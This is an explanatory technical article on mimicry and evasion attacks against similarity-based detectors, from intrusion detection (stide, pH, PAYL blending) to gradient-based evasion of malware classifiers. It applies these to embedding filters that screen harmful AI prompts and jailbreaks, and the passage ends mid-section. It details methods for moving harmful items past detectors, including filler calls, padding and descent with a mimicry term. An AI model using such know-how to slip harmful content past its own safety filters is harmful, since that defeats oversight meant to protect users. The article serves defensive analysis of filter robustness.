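# Mimicry attacks on similarity-based detectors and what they imply for embedding-based filters of harmful AI content

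## Similarity detectors, embeddings and the idea of mimicry

A similarity-based detector decides whether an item is harmful by measuring how close it is to stored examples. The item may be a file, a stretch of network traffic, a record of a program's behavior, or a piece of text. Computer security has relied on such detectors since the 1990s to catch break-ins and malicious software. AI developers now use them too, in filters that turn a user's prompt, or the completion a language model writes in reply, into a list of numbers and compare it with the lists for texts already known to be disallowed.

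A mimicry attack is one way to evade a detector of this kind. The attacker changes a harmful item until the detector places it close to harmless ones, while keeping the item harmful. Security researchers studied the attack in detail during the 2000s, mostly against intrusion detectors, which watch a computer or a network for signs of a break-in. Those detectors and AI filters both represent items as points and classify them by how close they are to other points. Whether the earlier results apply directly to AI filters depends on what the points represent and which examples the detector stores.

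### The parts of a detector

A similarity-based detector consists of a map, a set of stored examples and a threshold. The map turns an item into a point in a feature space, whose dimensions are the measurements the detector uses. For an email, these might be its length, the number of links and the share of words in capitals, which would make each email a point in three dimensions. The stored examples are points that the same map produced from items whose class was already known. The threshold is how close a new point must be to the stored examples for the detector's verdict to change.

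In symbols, let $\varphi$ be the map, $S$ the stored points and $\tau$ the threshold. A detector that stores harmful examples flags an item $x$ when

$$\max_{s \in S} \; \mathrm{sim}(\varphi(x), s) \geq \tau,$$

that is, when the most similar stored example is at least $\tau$ similar to it. A detector that stores harmless examples uses the same formula with the inequality reversed.

The map, the stored examples and the threshold can each fail on their own. If the map records only an email's length, number of links and share of capitals, an email asking for a bank password can have the same values as one about lunch, and no choice of examples or threshold will separate them. The stored examples cover only what somebody has collected. A single threshold has to work in both crowded and empty parts of the space.

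### Which examples the detector stores

An anomaly detector, or allowlist, stores examples of normal items and flags whatever is far from them. A bank does this when it blocks a card because a payment looks nothing like the customer's usual purchases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) describes a network detector that alerts an administrator when web activity during working hours rises well above its usual average of 13% of bandwidth.

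A signature detector, or blocklist, stores examples of harmful items and flags whatever is near them. A shop guard with photographs of known shoplifters works this way. So does a mail scanner that looks for an attachment named "freepics.exe", which Scarfone and Mell's guide lists as a sign of a known piece of malware.

A two-sided filter compares an item with both harmful and harmless examples and gives it the label of the examples it most resembles. For example, a mail program can store the messages its user moved to the spam folder and those the user left in the inbox, then file each new message with the group it resembles more.

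The choice matters even when nobody is trying to fool the detector. Scarfone and Mell judge that signature detection works very well on known threats and largely fails on unknown ones. Anomaly detection can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also raises many false alarms. For example, if a monthly maintenance job moves large files and did not run during the detector's training period, its next run will look like an attack. Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, add that an anomaly detector needs training, ideally in the place where it will run, and that legitimate changes in how people use a system can trigger it. Continually updating the stored examples helps with such changes, but an attacker who increases malicious activity slowly enough may then get it into the record of normal behaviour.

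### Text embeddings and cosine similarity

Filters can't count an email's meaning the way they count its more obvious features, so they represent it with a text embedding. This is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that a neural network produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) gives the example that the vectors for "dog" and "cat" are closer together than those for "cat" and "car", although "cat" and "car" are spelled more alike. The paper gives the usual vector length as 768 to 4096 numbers.

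According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026), an embedding model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token that depends on the tokens around it. It then merges these into one vector for the whole text, often by averaging them.

What makes the vectors track meaning is the training. Developers typically train the network contrastively: they give it a text together with one similar and one dissimilar text, and adjust it so that the similar pair moves together and the dissimilar pair apart. If $f^+$ is the similarity of the first pair and $f^-$ that of the second, the loss (the number that training drives down) for one such triple is, in *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025),

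$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f^+}}{e^{f^+} + e^{f^-}}.$$

The loss is 0.69 when both pairs are equally similar, and it falls to 0.37 when $f^+ = 0.8$ and $f^- = 0$. The formula has no term for harm, so harmful texts end up near each other only to the extent that the developers' choice of pairs happens to put them there.

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

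$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}.$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Take $a = (2, 1)$ and $b = (1, 2)$. Multiplying matching entries and adding gives $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 4$. Each vector has length $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{5}$, so the cosine is $4 / (\sqrt{5} \times \sqrt{5}) = 0.8$, an angle of about 37 degrees. For $a$ and $c = (-1, 2)$, the products add up to $-2 + 2 = 0$, so the vectors are perpendicular. Doubling $a$ to $(4, 2)$ changes neither result, because cosine depends only on direction. Several common embedding models scale their output to length one, according to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), so the sum of products is already the cosine.

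Baidya points out that the kind of similarity a model learns depends on its training. A model that places paraphrases close together will not necessarily place a question close to its correct long answer, so a filter that stores disallowed questions could miss a completion that answers one of them. High cosines can also mislead. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports that cosines between texts on one subject typically fall within a range only 0.05 to 0.10 wide, even when the texts express opposite sentiments. On that evidence, questions about how to poison someone and how to treat poisoning may well lie close together, leaving little room for a threshold to separate them.

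### Two kinds of error and the AUC

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses. Moving the threshold to lower one rate tends to raise the other. Suppose a signature detector gives five harmful items the similarity scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and five harmless items the scores 0.65, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

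| Threshold | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 60% (3 of 5 missed) | 0% |
| 0.55 | 20% (1 of 5 missed) | 20% (1 of 5 flagged) |
| 0.35 | 0% | 40% (2 of 5 flagged) |

Scarfone and Mell report that many organisations accept more false positives to get fewer false negatives, which means analysts spend more time on false alarms. That time grows with the volume of harmless traffic. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) measured a false positive rate of about 3% and a false negative rate of about 12% for the better of two filters that stored both ordinary prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its rules). On a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, a filter with a 3% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 30,000 of them.

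To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of harmful items caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The example has 25 such pairs, and the harmful item scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88.

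The AUC of 0.88 was measured on a fixed collection of items, and an attacker does not pick from that collection at random. If someone can rewrite a harmful item until it scores 0.15, none of the thresholds in the table will catch it, and the measured AUC will not change. A detector can therefore have a good AUC on last year's attacks and still miss almost every attack from someone who adapts.

### Mimicry and escape

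Scarfone and Mell use "evasion" to mean changing the form or timing of malicious activity so that it looks different but has the same effect. This covers two tasks that differ considerably in difficulty. In a mimicry attack, the attacker must make the harmful item similar to harmless ones. In an escape, the attacker only has to make the item different enough from known harmful examples, and it need not resemble anything harmless. An example in Scarfone and Mell's guide is a simple escape, in which an attacker renames the attachment "freepics.exe" to "freepics2.exe" so that a signature looking for the original name no longer matches.

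What the detector stores determines which of the two an attacker needs. Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, so each text is a direction in the plane. One known harmful example points at 0 degrees and one known harmless example at 90 degrees. The threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, and the attacker starts with a harmful item at 10 degrees.

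| Detector | An item passes if it lies | Smallest turn the attacker needs | Share of directions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | more than 37° from the harmful example | 27° | 80% |
| Two-sided | closer to the harmless example than to the harmful one | 35° | 50% |
| Anomaly | within 37° of the harmless example | 43° | 20% |

The detectors differ most in which items they let through. The signature detector passes any item that is far enough from the stored example, even one that resembles no ordinary text. The anomaly detector stops that item. The two-sided filter only requires an item to be closer to something harmless than to anything harmful, so an odd item far from both examples can still get through.

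Wagner and Soto developed the mimicry attack against anomaly detectors, the last row of the table, in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002). They left out signature detectors because attackers could typically bypass them "simply by varying the attack slightly". A filter that compares prompts with a stored set of known jailbreaks, like the one sketched in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025), is a signature detector. An attacker needs only an escape to get past it, and calling this mimicry makes the task sound harder than it is. The term fits better when a filter also uses harmless examples, as in *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which relies on harmful and benign prompts occupying distinct regions.

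However, embedding filters may be harder to evade than the signature detectors Wagner and Soto dismissed. The signatures in Scarfone and Mell's guide are strings, and one extra character is enough to prevent an exact match. An embedding filter flags any text whose vector is close enough to that of a stored example, which should catch many rewordings. Evasion is then easy only if some change to the text moves its vector a long way while preserving the harmful meaning, and contrastive training is supposed to make such changes rare.

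The older research showed that disguised attacks exist whenever the region a detector accepts contains something harmful. Researchers also developed methods for moving an item into that region, but had difficulty turning a chosen point in feature space back into a working file. This work studied programs, whose measured features can change while their effect on a machine stays the same. In a prompt or a completion, the harm lies largely in what the text means, which is roughly what an embedding is supposed to measure. The older findings may therefore carry over only in part to embedding filters.

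## When a disguised attack exists: the case of intrusion detection

Wagner and Soto aimed their attack at a family of detectors that Stephanie Forrest and colleagues introduced in an early form in 1996. These detectors watch system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it needs something outside its own memory, such as opening a file, sending data over a network or starting another program. The record of these calls is a sensible place to look for a break-in because a hijacked program that makes none can do little to the rest of the machine, though it can still compute wrong answers.

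### Forrest's detector

During a training period free of attacks, the detector stores every run of six consecutive calls that a program makes. Later it checks each run of six new calls against the store. Any run missing from the store counts as a mismatch, and enough mismatches close together raise an alarm. The standard implementation is stide, short for "sequence time-delay embedding", which is unrelated to neural embeddings.

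Stide is an anomaly detector whose stored examples are windows of normal calls. Its similarity measure is crude, since a window either matches a stored one exactly or doesn't match. Stide works because programs are repetitive. Wagner and Soto give the example of a mail program that writes to a file, starts listening on a network port and launches a new process in quick succession. Each call is ordinary, but a mail program is unlikely to make them in that order, so several windows will be new.

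The break-in often leaves no trace in the record. In a buffer overrun, for example, an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for, and the excess redirects the program to the attacker's code without a system call. Stide can only catch what the attacker does next, and by then the attacker controls the program and can choose which calls it makes and in what order.

### The condition for a disguised attack

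Let $A$, the acceptance set, contain every sequence of calls that raises no alarm. Let $M$, the goal set, contain every sequence that achieves what the attacker wants. Wagner and Soto's condition is that a disguised attack exists if and only if

$$A \cap M \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, if at least one sequence belongs to both sets.

This is nearly true by definition and holds for any detector, including an embedding filter. It still explains why a good AUC on known attacks is not enough. Those attacks are only a sample from $M$, and an attacker needs just one member of $M$ that lies in $A$.

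For call sequences, a program can search for such a member because a finite automaton can describe each set. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads symbols one at a time. For $A$, the state is the last five calls, since stide checks the next call against only those five. Each stored window gives a permitted move, and every other call leads to an alarm state that the automaton cannot leave.

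For $M$, the attacker starts with a list of necessary steps $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and a set $N$ of filler calls that have no effect on the attack. Every sequence of the form

$$N^* \, m_1 \, N^* \, m_2 \, N^* \cdots m_n \, N^*$$

belongs to $M$, where $N^*$ means any number of filler calls, including none. The automaton for $M$ only has to keep track of how many steps are done.

The search runs both automata side by side. It starts from the five calls the program made just before the attacker took over and explores every continuation that raises no alarm. If it completes all $n$ steps, its path is a disguised attack. If it runs out of continuations first, $A$ and $M$ do not overlap. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the automata.

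A small example uses four symbols, p, q, r and s, and windows of two instead of six. Suppose a normal run produced p q r p q r r p, so the detector stores the pairs pq, qr, rp and rr. The attacker takes over just after an r and needs p, then s, then r, and can use any symbol as filler. No stored pair contains s, so any sequence containing s raises an alarm and the overlap is empty. Now suppose the attacker realises the s was unnecessary.

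| Calls after takeover | Pairs the detector checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| p s r | rp, ps, sr | alarm at ps |
| p r | rp, pr | alarm at pr |
| p q r | rp, pq, qr | no alarm |

The shortened attack fails when carried out directly but succeeds with q as filler. The search covers only twelve combinations of last symbol (four) and steps done (zero, one or two). The successful sequence is identical to the program's normal cycle. A longer window would not help here, because the detector records which symbols occur, not what each one did.

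### Semantic no-ops

Wagner and Soto call the filler "semantic no-ops". An attacker can make one by issuing a system call with an invalid argument, such as a request to open a file that doesn't exist. The call fails and changes nothing, but the detector records an ordinary request to open a file. Wagner and Soto found that an attacker could turn nearly every Linux system call into a no-op this way. One exception was the call that ends the program, which works whatever its argument.

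The trick relies on a semantic gap, a difference between how the detector and the system behind it interpret the same item. Almost all detectors of the time recorded the names of system calls but ignored their arguments and whether the calls succeeded, so opening a shared library looked the same as opening the password file. An attacker could also merge several calls into one, or replace a call with another that did the same job.

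To run the search, the attacker needs to know roughly which windows the detector has stored. Wagner and Soto argue that this is realistic because the normal behavior of system software depends mostly on its version and configuration. An attacker could record the same program on several similar machines and keep only the windows common to all of them. This set will lack some windows that the real detector has, so the search will be stricter than necessary, but any sequence it finds will also pass the real detector.

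An embedding filter also has an acceptance set and a goal set, but the same search is harder to apply. An attacker can check whether a padded call sequence still does its harm by counting the completed steps, but has no comparably simple test for whether a reworded request still asks for the same thing.

### The test on pH

Wagner and Soto tried the method on pH (short for "process homeostasis"), a descendant of Forrest's detector and the only one whose source code they could obtain. pH raises alarms and also slows suspicious programs down. With $m$ mismatches among the last 128 calls, it delays the next call by $2^m$ units of time, or 1,024 units for ten mismatches.

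They trained pH on a file server over two days, using hundreds of large downloads. They then picked an existing exploit for that server more or less at random and confirmed that pH detected it. The exploit made 15 system calls. Nine were repetitions that they could merge into one, which left seven steps for the search.

The first search found no overlap. No chain of normal windows led to three of the seven calls, so any attack that used them would cause a mismatch. However, the attacker could do without all three. One prepared something for which the machine already had a substitute, and the other two were needed only to open an interactive session. Wagner and Soto dropped them and programmed the damage in advance instead, which gave an attack of eight steps.

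This time the search found a sequence of about 135 calls, all but eight of them filler. Each search took less than a second because the combined automaton had only a few tens of thousands of states. The adjustments by hand took a few hours in total. Wagner and Soto also ran the sequence through stide, which is stricter than pH, and found no mismatches. Changing how many mismatches pH tolerates would therefore have made no difference.

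The first result, an empty overlap, was correct for the set $M$ as first written, but that set left out attacks that would have served the attacker just as well. The defender is at a disadvantage because a single sequence in the overlap proves that a disguised attack exists, whereas an empty overlap proves safety only if $M$ includes every way of doing the harm. Listing every way is difficult for a file server and probably harder for harmful text.

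Wagner and Soto tested only one exploit on one server program, with one detector and one configuration of one operating system. They never turned the sequence into a working exploit or ran it against a protected machine. They did not measure how well an attacker could guess the stored windows on a real target. They concluded that the experiment establishes that a risk exists but gives little indication of its size.

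Inoue and Somayaji think researchers later took the risk too seriously. They reexamined the attacks in Forrest's 1996 paper and judged that only one, a buffer overflow in the mail program sendmail, could reasonably have used mimicry. Most of the others tricked a program into misusing its own features. In one case, sendmail wrote an undeliverable message over a file of the attacker's choosing. Such an attacker never controls the sequence of calls, so they cannot insert filler. The condition still applies, but $M$ is much smaller.

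They also report that a 2003 detector that checks the arguments of calls caught Wagner and Soto's sequence, because semantic no-ops tend to have strange arguments. But a detector that measures more needs more training and tends to raise more false alarms. Some researchers avoided the false alarms by deriving normal behavior from the program's code instead of from observation, but such a detector misses any attack that follows a path already in the code, which would include most of the attacks in Forrest's paper.

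### How much an attacker has to hide

Li and Das (2018), in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, give a different reason to doubt that mimicry is practical. They work with what they call a minimum foreign sequence, a run of calls that never occurs in the training record, although every shorter run inside it does. In the four-symbol example, pr and s are both minimum foreign sequences. Stide detects an attack exactly when its window is at least as long as the shortest such sequence in the attack. A successful disguise must therefore leave no foreign sequence that fits inside the window.

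Li and Das counted between 2 and 78 different minimum foreign sequences per run in recordings of real attacks. They conclude that the large numbers will greatly discourage mimicry, because an attacker would have to hide all of the sequences at once.

The number of foreign sequences in an attack is a weak measure of how hard it is to disguise. The count comes from attacks that nobody had tried to disguise, and many of the sequences are probably not separate obstacles. A single misplaced call can create one foreign pair with the call before it and another with the call after it. Wagner and Soto's search builds only call sequences that contain no foreign sequence short enough to detect, so it doesn't have to remove them one at a time. It reduced the mismatches to zero for an exploit that pH had detected. The count is a better measure of difficulty for an attacker who edits by hand and has no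 copy of the stored windows.

The same paper has a more useful result about the length of the window. Let $f$ be the length of the shortest foreign sequence in the attack, and $g$ the length of the shortest one in new but harmless behavior. A window of length $w$ detects the attack and raises no false alarms exactly when

$$f \leq w < g.$$

Such a window exists only if $f$ is smaller than $g$, meaning the attack looks strange over a shorter stretch than new harmless behavior does. Mimicry increases $f$. The defender can respond with a longer window, but once $w$ reaches $g$, new harmless behavior sets off alarms too.

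How much room this leaves depends on the program. Li and Das measured how much of the record of a program's normal behavior the detector had to train on before the rest contained no unfamiliar run of six calls or fewer. It was 15% for one set of sendmail recordings and 99% for the screen-locking program xlock, so even a window of six would give false alarms on xlock unless the training record was almost complete.

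### Blending into network traffic

Stide only checks for exact matches. PAYL, a detector for network traffic, is closer to an embedding filter because it measures a distance and compares it with a threshold. For each packet length, it learns the average frequency of every byte value in normal traffic and how much that frequency varies. Its score for a packet $P$ is

$$\text{score}(P) = \sum_i \frac{|\hat f(x_i) - f(x_i)|}{\sigma(x_i) + \alpha},$$

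where $\hat f(x_i)$ is the frequency of byte value $x_i$ in the packet, $f(x_i)$ its average in normal traffic, $\sigma(x_i)$ its standard deviation and $\alpha$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each packet is a point in a space with one dimension per byte value, and the score is its distance from the normal average.

When PAYL appeared, attackers already had polymorphic code, which escapes fixed signatures by encrypting itself differently in every copy. PAYL still caught it, because the copies didn't look like normal traffic. In 2006, *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, by Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, showed how to make such code mimic normal traffic.

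The attacker first watches some normal traffic to the target and uses it to approximate PAYL's profile. The attacker then replaces each byte value in the attack code with one that is common in normal traffic, pairing the most frequent value in the code with the most frequent in the traffic. A short decoder sent with the code reverses the replacement on the target machine. Finally, the attacker adds padding until the byte frequencies match the approximated profile.

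The least padding that gives a perfect match is easy to calculate. Suppose normal traffic is 50% a, 30% b and 20% c, and the attack code after replacement has 60 a's, 30 b's and 10 c's. The most overused letter is a, at $0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2$ times its normal frequency, so the final packet must be 1.2 times as long, or 120 letters. It needs 60 a's, 36 b's and 24 c's, so the attacker adds 6 b's and 14 c's. In a real packet, the decoder and the part that exploits the vulnerability must stay readable to the target machine, so the attacker must also account for their letter frequencies.

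Fogla and colleagues tested this on 15 days of web traffic to their own department. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days, about 4.4 million packets, and let the attacker learn from the last day. PAYL caught every copy of the attack made with CLET, an existing tool that adds padding but does not replace bytes. The blended versions evaded it. The attacker's surrogate stabilized after only 8 to 40 packets, depending on the packet length and the version of PAYL.

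The researchers also varied PAYL's threshold. The table shows how many packets the attacker had to split the attack across to avoid detection when each packet had its own replacement table.

| False positive rate | 418-byte packets | 730-byte packets | 1,460-byte packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| 1% | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Even when PAYL wrongly flagged a tenth of normal packets, the attack got through in five packets of 730 bytes. A stricter threshold only made the attacker send more packets, each with more room for padding.

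A second version of PAYL counts pairs of neighboring bytes, which captures some of their order. It gave higher scores to blended attacks but also to normal traffic, so its threshold had to rise too. Fogla and colleagues concluded that it was only marginally better. A more detailed measurement makes $A$ smaller only if normal items still fall well inside it.

### Hard in theory, quick in practice

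Blending against the second version of PAYL poses a difficulty that Wagner and Soto's search did not have. An attacker can choose each filler call separately to suit its neighbors, but a replacement table applies to the whole packet. Replacing one byte value with the letter e to fix a pair at the start may therefore create a forbidden pair further on.

Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, proved that finding a table or key that gets the encrypted code past a detector of this general kind is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They showed that a fast method for blending would also solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true and false values can be chosen to satisfy a certain kind of logical formula. Even deciding whether a blended attack exists is hard in this sense. Trying every possibility is impractical, since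 a 64-byte key with about 100 usable values per byte allows $10^{128}$ combinations.

NP-completeness gives a defender much less protection than it might seem to, because it concerns the worst case, and engineers routinely solve large instances of such problems with general-purpose software. Fogla and Lee expressed blending as an integer linear program, which minimises a sum subject to linear constraints on whole numbers. For the version of PAYL that counts single bytes, a commercial solver took an average of 6.5 seconds on a 2 GHz processor and came within 0.2% of the best possible match. For the version that counts pairs of bytes, they used a simple method that changes one part of the key at a time and keeps the best change. This method took about ten minutes with byte replacement.

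The attacker only needs a match below the threshold, not the best one. For single bytes, the earlier paper's simple method of pairing frequent values did almost as well as the solver. So a proof that optimal evasion is hard is weak evidence that a detector is safe. The same caution should apply to embedding filters, because an attacker there also needs only a text that passes.

### Imitation against a newer detector

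Both stide and PAYL use measurements that an intruder can set almost at will. Recent detectors are designed to use measurements that are harder to set. *IDSMorph* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a network detector that uses a neural network to turn each connection into an embedding. The input is the size, timing and direction of the packets, but not their content. A second embedding adds information about which clients use which services.

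For each service, such as a particular website, IDSMorph groups similar connections and treats the center of the largest group as normal. It compares each connection with others to the same service and with connections to similar services elsewhere. It also compares the client's behavior with that of other clients, both within the service and across all services. It raises an alarm if the connection is too far from normal in any of these four comparisons. IDSMorph is therefore an anomaly detector based on embeddings, although it embeds traffic rather than language.

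Fu and colleagues tested IDSMorph against several kinds of disguise, including traffic that copied the packet lengths and byte frequencies of normal connections. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 16 other detectors they tested lost more than 66 points under the disguises, and IDSMorph lost less than 2.

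In further tests, an attacker with full knowledge of normal traffic patterns imitated individual connections, and IDSMorph again lost less than 2 points. It lost less than 3 when the attacker also copied how legitimate users interact with a service. The imitated sessions still differed from real ones in how their steps followed one another.

These results are good evidence that copying normal traffic is no longer enough, but weaker evidence that $A$ and $M$ don't overlap. The attackers in these tests imitated normal traffic and hoped to land inside the acceptance set. Wagner and Soto searched the acceptance set itself, and later attacks on malware detectors used the detector's gradients to guide the search. Fu and colleagues describe no attack of either kind on IDSMorph. They say their result covers only the imitation they built, and that an attacker who coordinated imitation across many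 services might remove the remaining differences.

IDSMorph also depends on evidence that the attacker does not control. Fu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the devices on the network and cannot interfere with traffic between the others, so most of the behavior that defines "normal" comes from honest users. An attacker who dominated a group of connections could move the group's center. A filter that embeds one prompt at a time can also keep its stored examples out of the attacker's reach, but the attacker may have written the entire prompt that it compares with them.

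## Moving a sample towards harmless ones in feature space

Wagner and Soto could search for a disguised attack call by call, because each step offered a limited number of choices. Many later malware detectors compute a score from dozens or hundreds of measurements, too many to try every combination. An attacker who knows how the score behaves can instead make a series of small changes that each lower it. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues developed a general method for this, with an optional term that draws the item towards harmless examples.

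### Descending the score

Let $x$ be the vector of an item's measurements and $g(x)$ the detector's score, which Biggio and colleagues call the discriminant function. The detector lets the item through if $g(x)$ is negative and flags it otherwise. For a signature detector, $g$ could be the similarity to the nearest stored example minus the threshold. The attacker starts from a harmful item $x^0$ and solves

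$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \leq d_{\max}.$$

Here $d$ measures how much the attacker has changed the item, and $d_{\max}$ is the most they can change it. The attacker tries to make $g$ as low as possible, because a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch an item that barely passes.

The formula has no term for harm. It uses the limit $d_{\max}$ in place of the goal set $M$, on the assumption that an item close to $x^0$ still does what $x^0$ did. For a spam message, Biggio and colleagues suggest limiting the number of words the spammer can change, so that the message keeps its meaning. The limit is a rough substitute because changing one word can make a message useless to the spammer, and a complete rewrite can preserve everything the spammer needs.

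The attacker solves the problem by gradient descent. The gradient of $g$ points in the direction that raises the score fastest, so the attacker takes a small step the opposite way, recalculates the gradient and repeats. If a step goes beyond $d_{\max}$, the attacker moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. The attacker stops when another step no longer noticeably lowers the score. Where measurements must be whole numbers, the attacker moves to the neighboring valid point that best matches the direction of descent.

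### Two boundary shapes

The shape of the boundary, the set of points where $g(x) = 0$, determines whether descent gets an item past the detector. If the boundary encloses the harmful samples, everything outside it passes, and descent soon moves the item away from those samples and across the boundary. If it encloses the harmless samples, the detector flags everything outside it, so moving away from known harmful items does not help the item pass. The score may also be almost flat far from the harmless samples, leaving the attacker no slope to follow.

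The difference can be large. Suppose each sample has one measurement, harmful samples cluster at 0 and harmless ones at 10, and the attacker's item is at 0.5.

| | Boundary around the harmful samples | Boundary around the harmless samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score $g(x)$ | $e^{-x^2} - 0.5$ | $0.5 - e^{-(x-10)^2}$ |
| Items that pass | below −0.83 or above 0.83 | between 9.17 and 10.83 |
| Steepness of $g$ at 0.5 | 0.78 | about $10^{-38}$ |
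| Smallest change needed | 0.33 | 8.67 |

When the boundary surrounds the harmful samples, the attacker follows a clear slope and gets past the detector after a change of 0.33. If it instead surrounds the harmless samples, the slope is too small to alter the computed score, so descent never moves the sample. A change that evades the detector may still exist, but the attacker cannot find it from $g$ alone.

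A signature detector draws a boundary around the harmful samples, so an attacker only needs to move a sample outside it, which is called an escape. Evading an anomaly detector requires mimicry, because its boundary surrounds the harmless samples and the attacker has to move the sample inside. A detector trained on both classes can have either kind of boundary, or one that encloses neither class. An embedding filter can also have any of these three boundaries.

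An attacker who has only a surrogate is less certain to evade the detector, because descent often ends in a region with no training samples. Training does not determine the score there, so the surrogate and the real detector can disagree. Biggio and colleagues therefore advise such an attacker to aim for regions with many harmless samples, where the surrogate is more reliable and the score tends to be negative.

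### The mimicry term

To steer the descent towards those areas, they changed the objective to

$$F(x) = \hat g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right),$$

with the same limit $d_{\max}$. Here $\hat g$ is the attacker's estimate of the score, which equals $g$ if the attacker knows the detector exactly. The points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are harmless samples that the attacker has collected. The kernel $k$ is a function that is largest when $x$ lies exactly on $x_i$ and shrinks as the two move apart. The bandwidth $h$ sets how far the influence of each sample reaches.

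The average of the kernels over the harmless samples is a kernel density estimate, a smoothed measure of how densely those samples surround $x$. The formula subtracts this estimate, so the attacker lowers $F$ by moving $x$ to where harmless samples are dense. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this matters relative to lowering the score, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the original method.

In the example with harmless samples at 10, suppose the kernel is $e^{-|x-10|/h}$ with $h = 10$. Its slope at 0.5 is only about 0.04, but the attacker can follow it towards 10 until the item enters the accepted region. The mimicry term does not shorten the distance, so the item must still move 8.67 units, and the attack fails if $d_{\max}$ is smaller than that.

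Biggio and colleagues illustrated the effect with a detector that distinguished handwritten "3"s from "7"s. The attacker could change the 784 pixels by a total of 5,000 gray levels, about 2.5% of the largest change possible. With $\lambda = 0$, the detector soon classified the "3" as a "7", although the image hardly looked like one. With $\lambda = 10$, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. Mimicry did not help here, because this detector was easy to evade without it. The mixed image also shows a risk for the attacker, since an item that resembles harmless ones closely enough may stop being harmful.

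### The test on PDF files

The main experiment used 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 500 benign ones from the web. PDF files consist of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, and use keywords to label them. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. Removing an object can break a file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. The distance $d$ was the number of keywords added, up to 50.

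This restriction preserves the file's ability to do harm much better than a limit on distance alone, because the original malicious objects stay in the file. It also makes producing a file with the chosen counts fairly simple, though this is harder against detectors such as PDFrate, whose features depend on one another.

Biggio and colleagues trained three types of detector on 500 files at a time and tested them on the other 500, with the false positive rate fixed at 0.5%. The first was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds the results. The second was an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a file by its closeness to selected training files, and the third was a small neural network. The attacker knew the detector exactly in half of the tests. In the rest, the attacker built a surrogate detector from 100 files labeled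 with the real detector's verdicts.

Without mimicry, the attacker almost always evaded the linear SVM after adding 5 to 10 keywords. Evading the RBF SVM took somewhat more keywords, and the neural network seemed much more robust than either SVM. Using a surrogate lowered the success rate only slightly.

The mimicry term slowed attacks on the linear SVM. A linear detector's gradient is the same everywhere, so the quickest attack keeps adding the keyword weighted most strongly towards harmless until its count reaches the maximum, then moves on to the next. Most attacks began by adding "/Linearized", which marks a file arranged for fast viewing online.

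Suppose the score is $g = 10 - 2a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the counts of two keywords, and the malicious file contains neither. Adding six of the first keyword lowers the score to −2. If a typical harmless file has $a = 2$ and $b = 8$, imitating it also gives a score of −2 but takes ten additions. The score doesn't depend on how typical the file looks, so the four extra keywords don't help the attacker.

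Mimicry helped the attacker against the RBF version and the neural network, in some settings by a large margin. The neural network's score was almost flat away from the boundary, so for many malicious files plain gradient descent stopped after a few steps. The mimicry term gave the attack a direction to move in. Much of the network's apparent robustness therefore came from the weakness of the first attack. A detector may resist gradient descent only because its score is flat, and a defender can't tell whether this is the case without trying an attack that doesn't rely on the gradient.

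Biggio and colleagues concluded from the boundary shapes that a detector that encloses the harmless samples more tightly forces the attacker to imitate them, which may be impossible for a file that must also contain a working exploit. They expected the tighter boundary to raise the false positive rate.

### Blind spots and overlap

A tighter boundary helps only if disguised items and harmless ones differ in the measurements the detector uses. In *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017) distinguished two reasons why an altered item may pass. The first is that it may lie in a blind spot, a region far from all the training data that the detector treats as harmless because training had no samples there to penalize that choice. The defender can correct this by adding such items to the training data, labeled "malicious".

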